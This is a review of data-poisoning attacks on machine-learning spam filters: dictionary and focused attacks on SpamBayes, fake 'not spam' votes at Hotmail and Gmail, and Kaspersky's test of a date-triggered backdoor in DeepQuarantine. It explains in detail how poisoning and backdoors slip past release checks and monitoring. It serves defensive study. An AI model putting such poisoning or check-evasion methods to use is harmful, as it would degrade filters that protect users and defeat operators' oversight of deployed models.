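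The attacker's share of the text was much larger than 1%, however. At 204 attack messages, or 2%, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean mail, and the Aspell attack seven times as many. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of messages, attack messages making up 1% of the training set contained roughly three-quarters of its tokens.

Leaving very long messages out of training looks like a more useful defence than Nelson allows. Fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the corpus had more than 5,000 tokens. Nelson objects that the corpus lacks many of its original attachments, so real mail may be longer, and that an attacker could split the word list across several shorter messages. But dividing 90,000 words into messages of 5,000 takes 18 messages for each original one, so the attacker would need to send about 1,800 messages instead of 101, or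 about 15% of the training set.

Focused attacks don't need such bulk. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and attacked each one separately, using 300 attack messages and a mailbox of 5,000. To simulate an attacker guessing the target's words, they included each word with a fixed probability. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, 60% of the targets changed from ham to spam or unsure. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

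Nelson repeated this experiment in the thesis with two changes. The attacker knew an exact fraction of each target's words, rather than one that varied by chance, and all the targets had more than 100 tokens. The attack became much stronger. When the attacker knew half the words, every target's classification changed and 75% of targets went to spam, and 101 attack messages in a mailbox of 10,000 were enough to misclassify over 90% of targets. In mailboxes of about 1,000 messages, 1% poisoning is only about ten messages of ordinary length. An attacker who knew 30% of the words could still move 70% of targets out of ham, although the filter classified nearly all of those as unsure.

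### Rejecting harmful messages and moving the thresholds

The researchers' first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The operator trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then compares how many labelled messages each classifies correctly. If the new message causes significantly more errors, the operator leaves it out of the training set. In the first version, each small filter was trained on 20 messages and tested on 50 others, and the researchers averaged the result over five random draws.

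Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly labelled ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between those two values caught all the dictionary messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

In larger tests in the thesis, RONI again caught every dictionary attack message, but it also rejected about 3% of non-attack messages. When there was no attack, RONI reduced the share of ham labelled correctly from 97% to 95% but raised the share of spam labelled correctly from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some non-attack messages had been making the filter less accurate. Under the Usenet attack, RONI raised the share of ham labelled correctly from 47% to 95%.

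RONI requires a lot of computation, since the operator must train several filters to check one message. It may also slow learning, because a new kind of spam can resemble ham more than old spam does, and the test may reject it. This is a serious drawback, since people retrain the filter to catch new spam. The comparison also depends on mail the operator already holds, so it is probably less reliable if some of that mail is poisoned.

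RONI mostly failed against focused attacks. A focused attack message targets one future email, which may not resemble the known messages used in RONI's test. RONI removed 7% of attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew them all. When the attacker knew every word, RONI raised the share of targets delivered as ham from none to 21%, so the attack still worked on almost four in five.

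The second defence leaves the attack messages in the training set and moves the two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so spam may still score higher than ham even when both have passed the usual thresholds. The operator trains a filter on half the mail, scores the other half, and computes for each possible threshold t

g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t).

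The function g(t) is the share of spam among the messages that a threshold at t would misclassify. The operator sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95, or uses the looser pair of 0.10 and 0.90.

With these thresholds, the filter never labelled ham as spam at any level of dictionary attack, and it labelled only a moderate amount of ham unsure. But it labelled almost all spam unsure, even at 1% poisoning. The user keeps the real mail but has to sort it from the spam by hand, which is close to having no filter. The attack probably had this effect because spam already scored near the maximum, so raising the scores of ham left little space between the two.

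### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

People had argued for years about whether filters like SpamBayes, often called Bayesian because they use Bayes' rule of probability, could be poisoned. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that opinions tended to match what people sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose products were not Bayesian, claimed that poisoning worked. Process Software, which had a Bayesian product, and the programmer Paul Graham, who had popularized the method, claimed that it didn't. Graham-Cumming came from the project behind POPFile, another Bayesian filter.

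Graham argued in 2002 that a spammer would need words that are unusually common in one person's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends, and could not find out what they were. This is a reasonable argument about getting spam delivered, but it does not apply to a dictionary attack, because the attacker can include every word without knowing which ones matter.

Much of the dispute came from using "poisoning" to mean two different things. Graham-Cumming separates attacks that get spam delivered from those that make the filter block ham. Most of the studies in the review belong to the first group, and many of them tested evasion, since the researchers added innocent words to spam and checked whether an already trained filter let it through. A decade later, *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) still listed one such experiment as poisoning. In that experiment, reported in *On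 Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu found that adding common English words got spam past SpamBayes but not past CRM114. They recommended studying how retraining on such messages affects false positives, and Nelson and colleagues took up that question.

Graham-Cumming could draw on one earlier study of the blocking of ham, a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd. They added common English words to the spam that a filter trained on. In two tests, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. They proposed ignoring common words or treating them as neutral, but this would not protect the scores of rare words, which a dictionary attack shifts most.

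Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack, flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained a single invented word. Each one lowers the scores of real spam words by making them appear in a smaller share of all spam. The same happens to words left out of a focused attack. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered. The review concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

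The 2008 results contradict part of that verdict. A dictionary attack is practical because it needs only about a hundred messages, although RONI or a limit on message length can defeat it. The focused attack needs fewer words and usually gets past RONI, so neither part of the verdict applies to it.

Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) seems to contradict Nelson and colleagues more directly by finding that retraining protects a filter. Lowd and Meek trained two types of filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, then disguised spam by adding words the filters associated with ham. An attacker who could test messages on the filter needed no more than 30 well-chosen words to get half of the blocked spam through. In another experiment, the disguised messages reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. In tests they describe as preliminary,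 both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack once they had been retrained on examples of the disguised spam.

Both findings arise because retraining on spam full of innocent words makes the filter treat those words as weaker evidence of ham. This stops a spammer who uses them as a disguise, but it is also the dictionary attacker's goal. The two cases differ mainly in how many words are involved. Lowd and Meek added at most 100 words to a message, from a list of 1,000, and their filters used nearly 290,000 features, so most of the evidence for ham was untouched. A dictionary attack affects tens of thousands of words at once.

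Their study also contains a hint that the process happens in ordinary use. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to their filters. They cite the explanation that most email was already spam, and much of that spam contained random words. Spammers had apparently shifted the scores of those words without meaning to, but the filters still worked.

The paper by Nelson and colleagues soon reached the SpamBayes mailing list. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008), a SpamAssassin developer and co-author of the 2004 report, wrote that the new attack was very similar to the one in that report. Mason had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. Mason suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message and thought RONI might be worth adding. Van Gasse (2008), a user on the same list, wrote that they probably already did something like RONI by intuition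 on the few occasions when they had to train a filter by hand.

Spammers may not have been interested because the attack requires a lot of data and also helps other spammers. At eight bytes a word, 101 messages of 90,000 words come to about 70 megabytes for each mailbox or shared filter, and a victim who gives up on filtering then sees every spammer's mail. Mason's observation is weaker evidence about focused attacks, because these involve a modest number of normal-sized messages to one organization and the victim may never learn that an email went missing.

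### What later work found

Nelson's thesis reproduces four real emails, dated from 2006 to 2010, that resemble dictionary or focused attacks. They are word lists, some full of rare words such as "asphyxiate" and "bladderwort". Nelson takes messages like these as strong evidence that someone may have been attacking colleagues' filters, but adds that there were too few to poison a large service such as Gmail. The senders' aims aren't clear from the emails, and a spammer testing which words get through might send something similar.

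The thesis also drops the rule that attack mail always counts as spam. In what Nelson calls a pseudospam attack, the attacker sends harmless text, such as newspaper articles, with headers like those of the spam to come. *Misleading Learners* (2009) had already included this attack. If the user trains on these messages as ham, the filter learns to treat those headers as a sign of ham. With a few hundred of the messages in a mailbox of 10,000, the filter labelled more than 80% of the attacker's later spam as ham or unsure, up from about 10%. Other spam was mostly unaffected. Nelson finds this attack less plausible than the other two, because the user has to mistake the messages for wanted mail or neglect to correct the filter.

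An attacker with full control over labels can do even more. Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, planted a backdoor in a neural network by adding a fixed quotation to the end of a tenth of the training spam and relabelling those messages as ham. Nearly all spam ending with the quotation then got through, compared with 12% to 25% for networks trained on clean data, and accuracy on normal mail stayed satisfactory. A supplier of data or models could carry out this attack, but someone who can only send mail to a filter could not relabel the messages this way.

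*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes a filter that represents spam as a mixture of two groups with different word frequencies, instead of testing messages one at a time. When attack messages full of ham words enter the training set as spam, almost all of them fall into one group, and the word frequencies of the other group, which represents real spam, hardly change. The filter's accuracy stayed around 90% at every attack strength, while a standard filter's accuracy dropped quickly as the attack grew. The attack messages were no longer than ordinary spam, so a limit on message length would not have stopped them. But their words came from the general vocabulary of ham, so the defence was tested against something like a dictionary attack.

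Focused attacks remain harder to defend against. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) calls defending against them a persistent challenge, because the attacker knows something about the target message that the defender cannot easily test for. Its evidence is the 2008 experiments, which used a filter that learns only from the words and headers of one organization's mail.

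## Webmail filters that learn from users' spam reports

A stranger who attacks SpamBayes through the text of messages has to accept whatever labels the recipient gives those messages. On webmail services such as Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo Mail, attackers can also label messages themselves, because anyone can open an account. A spammer can send a message to an account they control, find it in the spam folder and click "Not Spam", which lets them choose both the training example and its label. Most of the evidence comes from the companies under attack and people who worked for them, and it covers how the attacks worked well but includes little about how much damage they did.

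### How a click changes the shared filter

Hearn (2014), who spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team, describes the system in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*. Gmail gave each sending domain a reputation from 0 to 100. A score of 70 meant that Gmail considered about 30% of the sender's mail spam. The score was a moving average in which users' clicks counted for much more than the filter's own verdicts, so that users could correct the filter. Gmail later scored other features the same way, such as the domains in a message's links. According to Taylor and colleagues, Gmail immediately labelled mail from sources with very low scores as spam.

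Suppose a spammer has sent 1,000 messages and 700 of them count as spam, which gives it a score of 30. If the spammer sends another 1,000 to its own accounts and marks them all "not spam", the score rises to 65. With 6,000 such messages instead of 1,000, it would reach 90. This calculation ignores the moving average and the extra weight on clicks, both of which would make the spammer's new clicks count for more.

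Fake votes help spammers even if they work only briefly. Gmail had to deliver mail from senders with no reputation to find out whether users wanted it. The first version of the system took hours to settle on a score, and spammers tried to finish sending before it did. Google eventually replaced it with one that updated scores continuously. This left spammers less time, but they can recover some of it by using fake votes to delay a bad score.

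### Bought accounts at Hotmail

In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, whom it had already sued for spamming in 2003, along with several associates and companies. Microsoft alleged that the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate. The company believed this was one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail, according to its statement *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010).

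The accounts moved up to 200,000 messages a day from junk folders to inboxes, according to the complaint as reported in MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*. An associate then allegedly contacted Microsoft and cited the resulting statistics as proof that users wanted the mail. Microsoft believed this and unblocked the messages, so the fake votes misled its staff as well as its filter. These are Microsoft's allegations, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment, but Microsoft had little reason to invent the claim that its own staff were fooled.

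The defendants did not need to know how the filter worked, but they did have unusually good feedback. *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) quotes the complaint as saying that they joined two Microsoft reporting programmes under false pretences and so obtained detailed data about their own mail. One defendant allegedly sold ready-made Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand.

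In *Beware the TINS Army*, the mail-delivery consultant Laura (2010) describes a client who proposed signing up for hundreds or thousands of webmail accounts and clicking "not spam" on the client's own mail. Laura replied that Yahoo, Hotmail and AOL all notice this, and that Yahoo was likely to block the sender permanently.

### Hijacked accounts and the 2011 voting study

Gmail accounts became more expensive as Google made bulk sign-ups harder. Hearn recalls a starting price of about $25 per thousand, and *Abuse at scale* (Hearn, 2012) gives $120 to $150 for accounts verified by phone. Spammers turned to stealing real people's accounts. From 2010, attackers tried more than a million stolen logins a day at Google and got into over 100,000 accounts a day, though Hearn says Google had largely stopped this on Gmail two years later. Stolen accounts are useful for fake voting because they come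 with their owners' honest histories.

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) analysed four months of votes from "a large Web mail provider", probably Yahoo Mail, since two of the four researchers had recently worked at Yahoo's research lab. It found that spammers' bots controlled large collections of compromised accounts, sent spam from them, and voted "not spam" on spam the accounts received. These votes labelled spam as legitimate in the filter's data, and the spammers' network addresses could keep sending for longer.

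A single hijacked account that casts a few votes looks much like an honest user with unusual preferences. The researchers therefore used clustering, which groups accounts by how similarly they behave and can reveal accounts acting together even when each one looks normal. Their method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They report that it was nearly ten times more effective than existing clustering methods, which were designed to detect bots that send spam.

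If 0.17% is the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, a service with 100 million honest accounts would flag 170,000 of them. These errors would do little harm if the service only ignored those users' votes, but a lot if it locked their accounts. The count of accounts also doesn't show how much extra spam reached users' inboxes.

### Gmail's four attempts in 2017–2018

The best-known report of vote fraud at Gmail is *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), by Elie Bursztein, then head of Google's anti-abuse research. He writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report massive amounts of spam as not spam. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls this type of integrity attack model skewing, because it aims to shift the boundary between good and bad mail in the attacker's favour.

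Bursztein does not say whether any attempt worked. He also does not say how many fake reports there were, how many user accounts sent them, what share of the training data they made up or how Google spotted them. Google could only count the attempts it noticed, so its total would omit any that succeeded undetected. His description is strong evidence that spammers thought the attack worth repeating seven years after the Hotmail lawsuit, but it reveals little about how easily fake reports can change Gmail's filter.

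Some marketers have since paid for a milder version. "Warm-up" services exchange mail among their customers' accounts to improve each sender's reputation. GMass ran a network of more than 80,000 accounts until January 2023, when it closed the service because Google had threatened to cut off its access to Gmail. Warmup Inbox, a rival service, promises in its advertisement *New Gmail Update* that all its warm-up messages will be marked as not spam. This shows that there is a market for such votes, but it doesn't show that they work.

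*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studied fake votes outside email. It found that roughly a thousand votes could change the rankings in a simulated copy of Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. Gmail has vastly more voters, so that number does not apply to it.

### False complaints against legitimate senders

Attackers can use the same buttons to get good mail blocked. An attacker could subscribe many accounts to a competitor's newsletter and report every issue as spam, which would be a targeted availability attack. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and gives examples from outside email. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in the app stores, and a post on a black market discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Hearn warned that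 companies could interfere with each other's mail through false reports, and said Google had seen similar abuse in its advertising system.

False complaints are hard to disprove. Gmail's working definition of spam, in Hearn's words, was "whatever our users say spam is", so it had no independent standard for checking a complaint. Honest users also report mail that isn't spam, and Hearn said in a 2012 talk that individual abuse reports are so uneven that they are useful only in aggregate. Fastmail's *What if “This is spam” really isn't?* tells users who click by mistake that most providers look for multiple reports. This protects senders from accidental reports, but an attacker with many accounts can file several.

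Small senders are probably the most exposed. Google tightened its requirements for senders in 2024, and Suped's *Is Google clamping down on cold lead automation tools* gives the maximum complaint rate as 0.3%. A company whose daily mailing reaches 1,000 Gmail users would hit that limit with three complaints. Leave Me Alone, which sells inbox-cleaning software, says that Gmail has been rejecting more non-compliant bulk mail since November 2025. Pushing a sender over the limit abuses the feedback system, but because the limit is fixed rather than learned, the attack is poisoning only if the same complaints also train the filter.

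Bursztein advises against letting feedback trigger a penalty directly, and recommends that the operator first judge whether the feedback is authentic and then combine it with other signals. According to Wen, Gmail uses a language model to review user-reported spam. This review might provide one such signal, although Wen presents the model as a way to catch more spam.

Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback paid for it. Google had seen attackers inflate the ratings of legitimate content to get innocent people punished. Yahoo's permanent blocks carry the same risk, because a company could buy fake "not spam" votes for a competitor's email so that Yahoo would detect them and block the competitor.

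### Limiting what each account contributes

Bursztein recommends three safeguards against model skewing but doesn't say exactly how Gmail applies them. The first is to stop a small group of users or network addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. An operator can cap the number of examples per user or give each further report from the same user less weight. If a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third and so on, 100 reports from one account have the weight of about 5.2 full reports.

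Attackers can get around a per-account cap by using more accounts, since 100 accounts with one report each still count as 100 reports. The attack on Hotmail would have passed a strict cap, because even if the defendants had only one million accounts, 200,000 votes a day comes to one vote per account every five days. A cap therefore works only as well as the controls that keep attackers from opening or stealing accounts. At the 2012 price, 100,000 phone-verified Gmail accounts would have cost $12,000 to $15,000, which might deter a small spammer but not someone with a profitable campaign.

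A low cap would also discard many honest labels from the most diligent users. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) found in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that a few Yahoo Mail users label a great deal of mail while most label little or none.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

The second safeguard is to run the new model and the current one on the same traffic and see how often they disagree. In a dark launch, the new model scores live mail but its verdicts have no effect. Operators can also use the new model on a small part of the traffic or test it on stored mail. A sudden increase in mail that only the new model accepts would be a reason to delay the release.

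A narrow attack may not cause a visible jump in the number of changed verdicts. If a service handles two billion messages a day, 200,000 newly accepted spam messages change 0.01% of the verdicts, and an update without poisoned data could easily change more. The comparison also misses spam that has not been sent yet, so an attacker could train the filter to trust a link or domain and start the main campaign after the release.

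An attacker can also avoid detection by changing the filter gradually. If each version moves only slightly further in the attacker's favour, every comparison with the previous version looks normal. Comparing with a much older version would reveal the total change, but that version would also disagree about a lot of new spam. Someone would still have to decide which model was right, and they could not rely on user votes if the attacker had cast them.

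### Testing against a fixed set of examples

Bursztein's third safeguard is a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that a new model must classify accurately before release. Because the operator chooses the examples, fake votes should not affect their labels. The set also stays the same between versions, so it can reveal gradual damage that a comparison with the previous model misses.

The test set can only detect damage to the kinds of mail it contains, so a filter that has learned to trust a new spam campaign will pass if nothing in the set resembles that campaign. A filter can also pass while failing completely on a campaign that is in the set. With 100,000 examples and a required accuracy of 99.9%, it can get 100 wrong, which could include all 50 messages from one campaign. Setting a separate required accuracy for each type of attack would help detect such failures, but not failures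 on campaigns missing from the set.

A fixed test set becomes outdated, but adding new examples from live mail can bring in the attacker's messages and labels. The next part covers an experiment in which release checks failed on DeepQuarantine, a Kaspersky filter trained on the verdicts of the company's own filter.

### Separating personal taste from the shared filter

Attenberg and colleagues tried to limit how much one user's bad votes affect other users. Their filter adds a shared set of word weights to a personal set for each user, so one person's unusual votes can change that person's filter without changing everyone else's much. Storing millions of personal filters would take hundreds of terabytes, so they used a hash function to map all the weights into one fixed-size table, where some weights share a slot.

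With a large enough table, the combined filter left 30% less spam in inboxes than a purely shared one in a test on 3.2 million emails from 400,000 users. The researchers then simulated malicious users on a public collection of 75,419 emails by randomly labeling the emails of 20% or 40% of recipients. Both filters got worse, but the combined one did clearly better when the table was large.

They argue that random labels are a harder test than consistently wrong ones, because a personal filter could learn to reverse labels that are always wrong. That is reasonable for a user who votes wrongly on everything, but the spammers at Hotmail voted the same way on the same mail from many accounts. In a filter like this one, 1,000 accounts that each vote once for a link would adjust the link's shared weight 1,000 times and each personal weight only once, so most of the effect would be on the weight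 that everyone uses.

### When hidden text becomes poison

Spammers have also revived the old trick of confusing filters by hiding harmless words in the message itself. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых*, reports that the security company Barracuda had counted more than a million phishing emails with hidden text since April 2026. The senders hide the words from the reader by, for example, setting the font size to zero or placing the text outside the visible area. Barracuda says conventional mail gateways can now detect such text, while most AI-based filters treat hidden and visible words alike.

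This is evasion, and storing the message does not change the model. If the operator later retrains on the message, the effect depends on its label. Suppose the message reaches the inbox, nobody reports it, and the operator labels unreported messages as ham. The phishing text then poisons the training set, whether or not the sender planned it, and the next model may classify similar messages as ham even without the hidden words.

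If users do report the message, the label is correct, but a filter that treats hidden and visible text the same may learn the harmless words as signs of spam, as SpamBayes did in the dictionary attack. An operator can reduce both risks by marking the hidden words before adding the message to the training set. The model could then learn that hiding text is a sign of spam, without learning anything from the hidden words.

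## Kaspersky's DeepQuarantine, trained on its own filter's verdicts

An attacker needs accounts to vote from to mislead Gmail's filter, but if a filter learns from another program's verdicts, anyone can get a message labeled "spam" without an account by writing one that the other program will recognize as spam. The Russian security company Kaspersky runs a filter of this kind, DeepQuarantine, and its researchers attacked it themselves. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes the results. It probably dates from December 2021, since Securelist's archive lists it just after other posts from that month.

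Kaspersky regularly updates its spam filters, and an updated filter would catch most of the spam that an earlier version missed, but by then the recipient already has it. *DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail* (Benkovich, Dedenok and Golubev, 2020) describes a system that delays suspicious messages so that updated filters can check them. When a message has passed the ordinary filters, the customer's mail software sends its headers to Kaspersky's servers, where a neural network estimates the probability that it is spam. If the probability is high, the software holds the message for a while, scans it again with the newest rules, and delivers it if the scan still finds nothing.

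The network uses the Message-ID (an identifier that the sending program gives each message), the order of the headers, and the X-Mailer field, which names the program. Spammers often write their own mailing programs, which fill in these fields carelessly or fake them. Kaspersky's example is a fake PayPal message whose Message-ID is a random string with no domain. The form of the Message-ID and the order of the headers both depend on the mail program, so a forger has to make all three match.

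Benkovich and colleagues trained the network on 120 million messages and tested it on 40 million later ones, with about 40% spam in each set. At the threshold they chose, 99.8% of the messages it flagged were spam (its precision), and it flagged 82.3% of all the spam (its recall). In a four-week trial on live mail, it caught up to 30% of the spam that the ordinary filters missed.

### A label for the whole message, a lesson about the headers

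The labels come from the ordinary filters. When Kaspersky's software scans a message for a customer who has agreed to share data, it sends the headers and the filters' verdict to the company's servers. The headers automatically become a training example, with the verdict as the label.

Kaspersky's US patent, *System and method for identifying spam email* (2024), explains that a security company can collect spam in traps, buy it or exchange it with competitors, but cannot lawfully get other people's private mail in these ways. Kaspersky therefore trains on messages "caught by spam signatures" and messages not caught by them, instead of on mail that someone has checked. A signature is a fingerprint computed from part of a known spam message. According to the patent, signatures almost never match legitimate mail, so the spam labels should be very reliable. The labels for the other class are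 less reliable because it includes any spam that the signatures missed.

DeepQuarantine is vulnerable because its labels and its training examples can come from different parts of a message. The ordinary filters can base their verdict on the body, such as on a known phishing link, while DeepQuarantine learns only from the headers. A sender can therefore use the body to trigger the label and choose which headers the network will learn to associate with it.

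This is clean-label poisoning, as in the attacks on SpamBayes, because the attacker's messages really are spam. But a program's verdict is more predictable than a user's. The attack also works if nobody reads the mail, and even if the ordinary filters block every message.

Kaspersky's researchers imagined an attacker who wants Kaspersky's filter to quarantine the mail a rival company sends to Kaspersky's customers. This is a targeted availability attack. The attacker learns which headers the rival's mail program produces, then sends the customers obvious spam with similar headers. If the next version of the network is trained on that spam, it may start classifying the rival's real mail as suspicious.

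### Imitating a company's headers

The researchers simulated the attack without sending any mail. They added headers that imitated a chosen company, labelled as spam, to clean training and test samples in the same proportion. The article lists the proportions as "0.1, 1.5 and 10%", probably a misprint for 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. It discusses results at 1% and 5%, and each set of charts of the model's confidence has five panels, enough for a clean model and four levels of poison.

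In the first experiment, the fake Message-IDs combined the company's real domain with random characters of the right length. The header order and X-Mailer field matched those of the company's mail program. The researchers then tested the retrained network on the company's genuine mail. At about 5% poison, the network strongly tended to quarantine that mail.

In a training set of 100 million messages, 5% is 5 million, and Kaspersky thinks its monitoring would probably detect that many. If 40% of the set were spam, as in the original data, the poison would make up more than a tenth of the spam, and every poisoned message would carry the same company's domain.

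The attack probably needed so much poison because many other companies use the same mail program. Their legitimate messages have the same header order and X-Mailer field, so the training data contains plenty of evidence that both are harmless. To see which parts of the headers mattered, the researchers hid each in turn and measured how the network's confidence changed. When there was too little poison for the attack to succeed, the network relied mainly on the Message-ID. When the attack worked, the network relied about equally on all three inputs, which suggests that it had learned the company's whole combination of headers.

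### A date as the trigger

Some mail programs write the time of sending into the Message-ID. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the fake messages a timestamp that matched the new model's release date. Fake messages then had to make up only 0.1% of the training data for the network to treat the company's mail as suspicious on that day. That is 100,000 messages in a set of 100 million, a fiftieth of what the first attack needed.

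The likely reason is that the operator collects the training data before the release, so the data contains no legitimate messages with the release date that could weaken the association between that date and spam. Extra clean text similarly failed to weaken the backdoors in language models.

The trigger in this backdoor is a date, which the rival's own mail program adds to its messages when the day comes, so the attacker has nothing more to do. The trigger that Roychoudhury and Veldanda used, a closing quotation, works only if the spammer adds it to every message.

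Adding more poison made the attack less precise. At 1% poison, the network relied mostly on the timestamp, and it wrongly quarantined more mail from other companies whose Message-IDs also began with a timestamp. These extra mistakes may make the attack easier to notice.

Outsiders are unlikely to know when Kaspersky will release a model, so in the third experiment the researchers moved the timestamp to a year after the release. In testing, the network then treated the company's current mail as a clean network would, at every level of poison. This also supports the idea that the date made the second attack so efficient. At 0.1% poison, the researchers' check had found that the network relied on the domain, the mail program and the header order, with no sign that it used the timestamp, yet changing the date was enough to stop the poison from affecting the company's current mail.

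Trial releases cannot reveal a delayed backdoor like this, because no live or stored message will have next year's date. To find it by testing, the operator would have to guess the trigger and try it, for example by changing the dates on old messages and scoring them again. Kaspersky calls this the most dangerous of its three results because such an attack is almost impossible to detect.

That may be too pessimistic. The researchers report no test with mail dated a year ahead, so they showed that the poison is hard to find but not that it would work when the date arrived. Kaspersky also replaces its models. *How it Works*, a Kaspersky article in Infosecurity Magazine about what appears to be the same network, describes regular training on hundreds of millions of header records. After a year, the poisoned version would probably be out of use. The backdoor would survive only if later versions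 had trained on the same poisoned messages, which would happen if the operator kept all its old mail for training but not if it used only recent mail.

### Why precision and recall barely moved

In all three experiments, the poison barely changed the network's precision and recall, so Kaspersky could have released the poisoned model. The change was small partly because one company sends very little of the world's mail. Suppose the 40 million test messages include 1,000 legitimate ones from the victim, and the poisoned network quarantines them all. The clean network already flags about 26,400 legitimate messages by mistake, so another 1,000 would hardly lower precision.

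The test set was also poisoned, as it would be in a real attack, because Kaspersky draws its training and test data from the same stream. The network correctly recognizes the fake messages as spam, which improves its test results. Here is the effect of adding poison equal to 5% of the test set, or 2 million messages, if the network catches all of them:

| Model and test set | Precision | Recall |
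| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean model, clean test set | 99.80% | 82.3% |
| Poisoned model, clean test set | 99.79% | 82.3% |
| Poisoned model, poisoned test set | 99.82% | 84.3% |

On these assumptions, the poisoned model scores slightly better than the clean one. Keeping the poison out of the test set would barely have exposed the damage, since precision would have fallen by only 0.01 percentage points. Measuring errors separately for each sending company would have exposed it, because the victim's error rate would have risen from almost zero to 100%.

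### Measuring how far the scores moved

Kaspersky's researchers considered the same safeguards that Google's Bursztein recommends for Gmail and found problems with each. For example, an attacker can get around a limit on how much training data any one source contributes by sending from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The researchers preferred to compare each new model with the last stable one, but they still had to decide what to compare.

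Precision and recall showed no sign of the poisoning, so they tried standard statistical tests of whether the two models' scores differed. On large samples of mail, the tests found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data, because even tiny differences become significant in a large enough sample. On smaller samples, the tests often found no difference, since the sample might not include any messages from the victim. If the victim sent 1,000 of 24 million legitimate messages, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a one-in-three chance of including any of them.

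The researchers then noticed that clean models spread their scores on legitimate mail in much the same way, while a poisoned model can produce a small extra group of high scores. To measure this, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change in score that would turn one set of scores into the other. For two lists of the same length, the calculation is to sort each from lowest to highest and average the gaps:

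W = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n,

where the a's are the old model's sorted scores and the b's are the new model's.

Suppose a sample has only five legitimate messages:

| Model | Sorted scores | Distance from old model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 |
| New, clean | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.02 |
| New, poisoned | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.14 |

Most of the 0.14 comes from the highest score, which rose from 0.3 to 0.9. That rise contributes as much as 60 messages whose scores each change by 0.01. The measure therefore suits an attack that greatly changes the scores of a few messages.

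To interpret a distance, the operator needs to know how much clean models normally differ. The researchers found the usual range of distances by training models on clean data from different periods and repeatedly drawing samples of their scores (bootstrapping). A new model fails the test if its distance lies well outside that range. In the example, if clean versions normally differ by less than 0.05, the operator would release the clean model and hold back the poisoned one.

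The test passed the clean models and flagged those poisoned with imitated headers or release-date timestamps. It missed the delayed backdoor, as the researchers expected, because that backdoor did not affect current scores. They conclude that the test can detect most attacks of this kind in good time.

They do not report how often the test raises false alarms or how much of the sampled mail came from the victim. The victim's share matters a great deal because if 1,000 of 24 million messages rise by 0.8, the distance grows by only about 0.00003, and the test would detect that only if clean versions differed by less. It probably protects large senders better than small firms. The test also shows only that the scores have moved, so an analyst would still have to find out which messages were affected and why.

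Kaspersky recommends defending against delayed backdoors by auditing the training data in detail and deliberately attacking the model before release. A simple check might catch this trigger, because a message that arrives with next year's date in its Message-ID is suspicious. A trigger that looked ordinary would be much harder to find.

### How much of this an outsider could do

According to Securelist, an attacker has to know which features the network uses and where its training data comes from. The researchers knew both, and anyone who read the company's publications could have learned them. Benkovich and colleagues first published the network's three inputs in September 2019. *Method for Recognizing a Message as Spam Through Anti-Spam Quarantine* (Benkovich, Golubev and colleagues, 2021), a Russian patent published in June 2021, about six months before the attack article, describes comparing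 new messages with those that signatures had already identified as spam. The attacker in the experiments is therefore gray-box.

This attacker also needs no surrogate model or gradient, because copying the victim's headers is enough. Securelist concludes that attackers "do not need to be data scientists". In Kaspersky's *How to keep a business safe from attacks through AI's machine-learning* (2022), however, Alexey Antonov, who works on the company's malware detection, said that attacks on machine learning required highly skilled data scientists and a lot of effort, and were not yet happening on a large scale. Both could be right, since Antonov's team had worked on fooling a finished malware detector, which is a different problem from imitating a company's headers.

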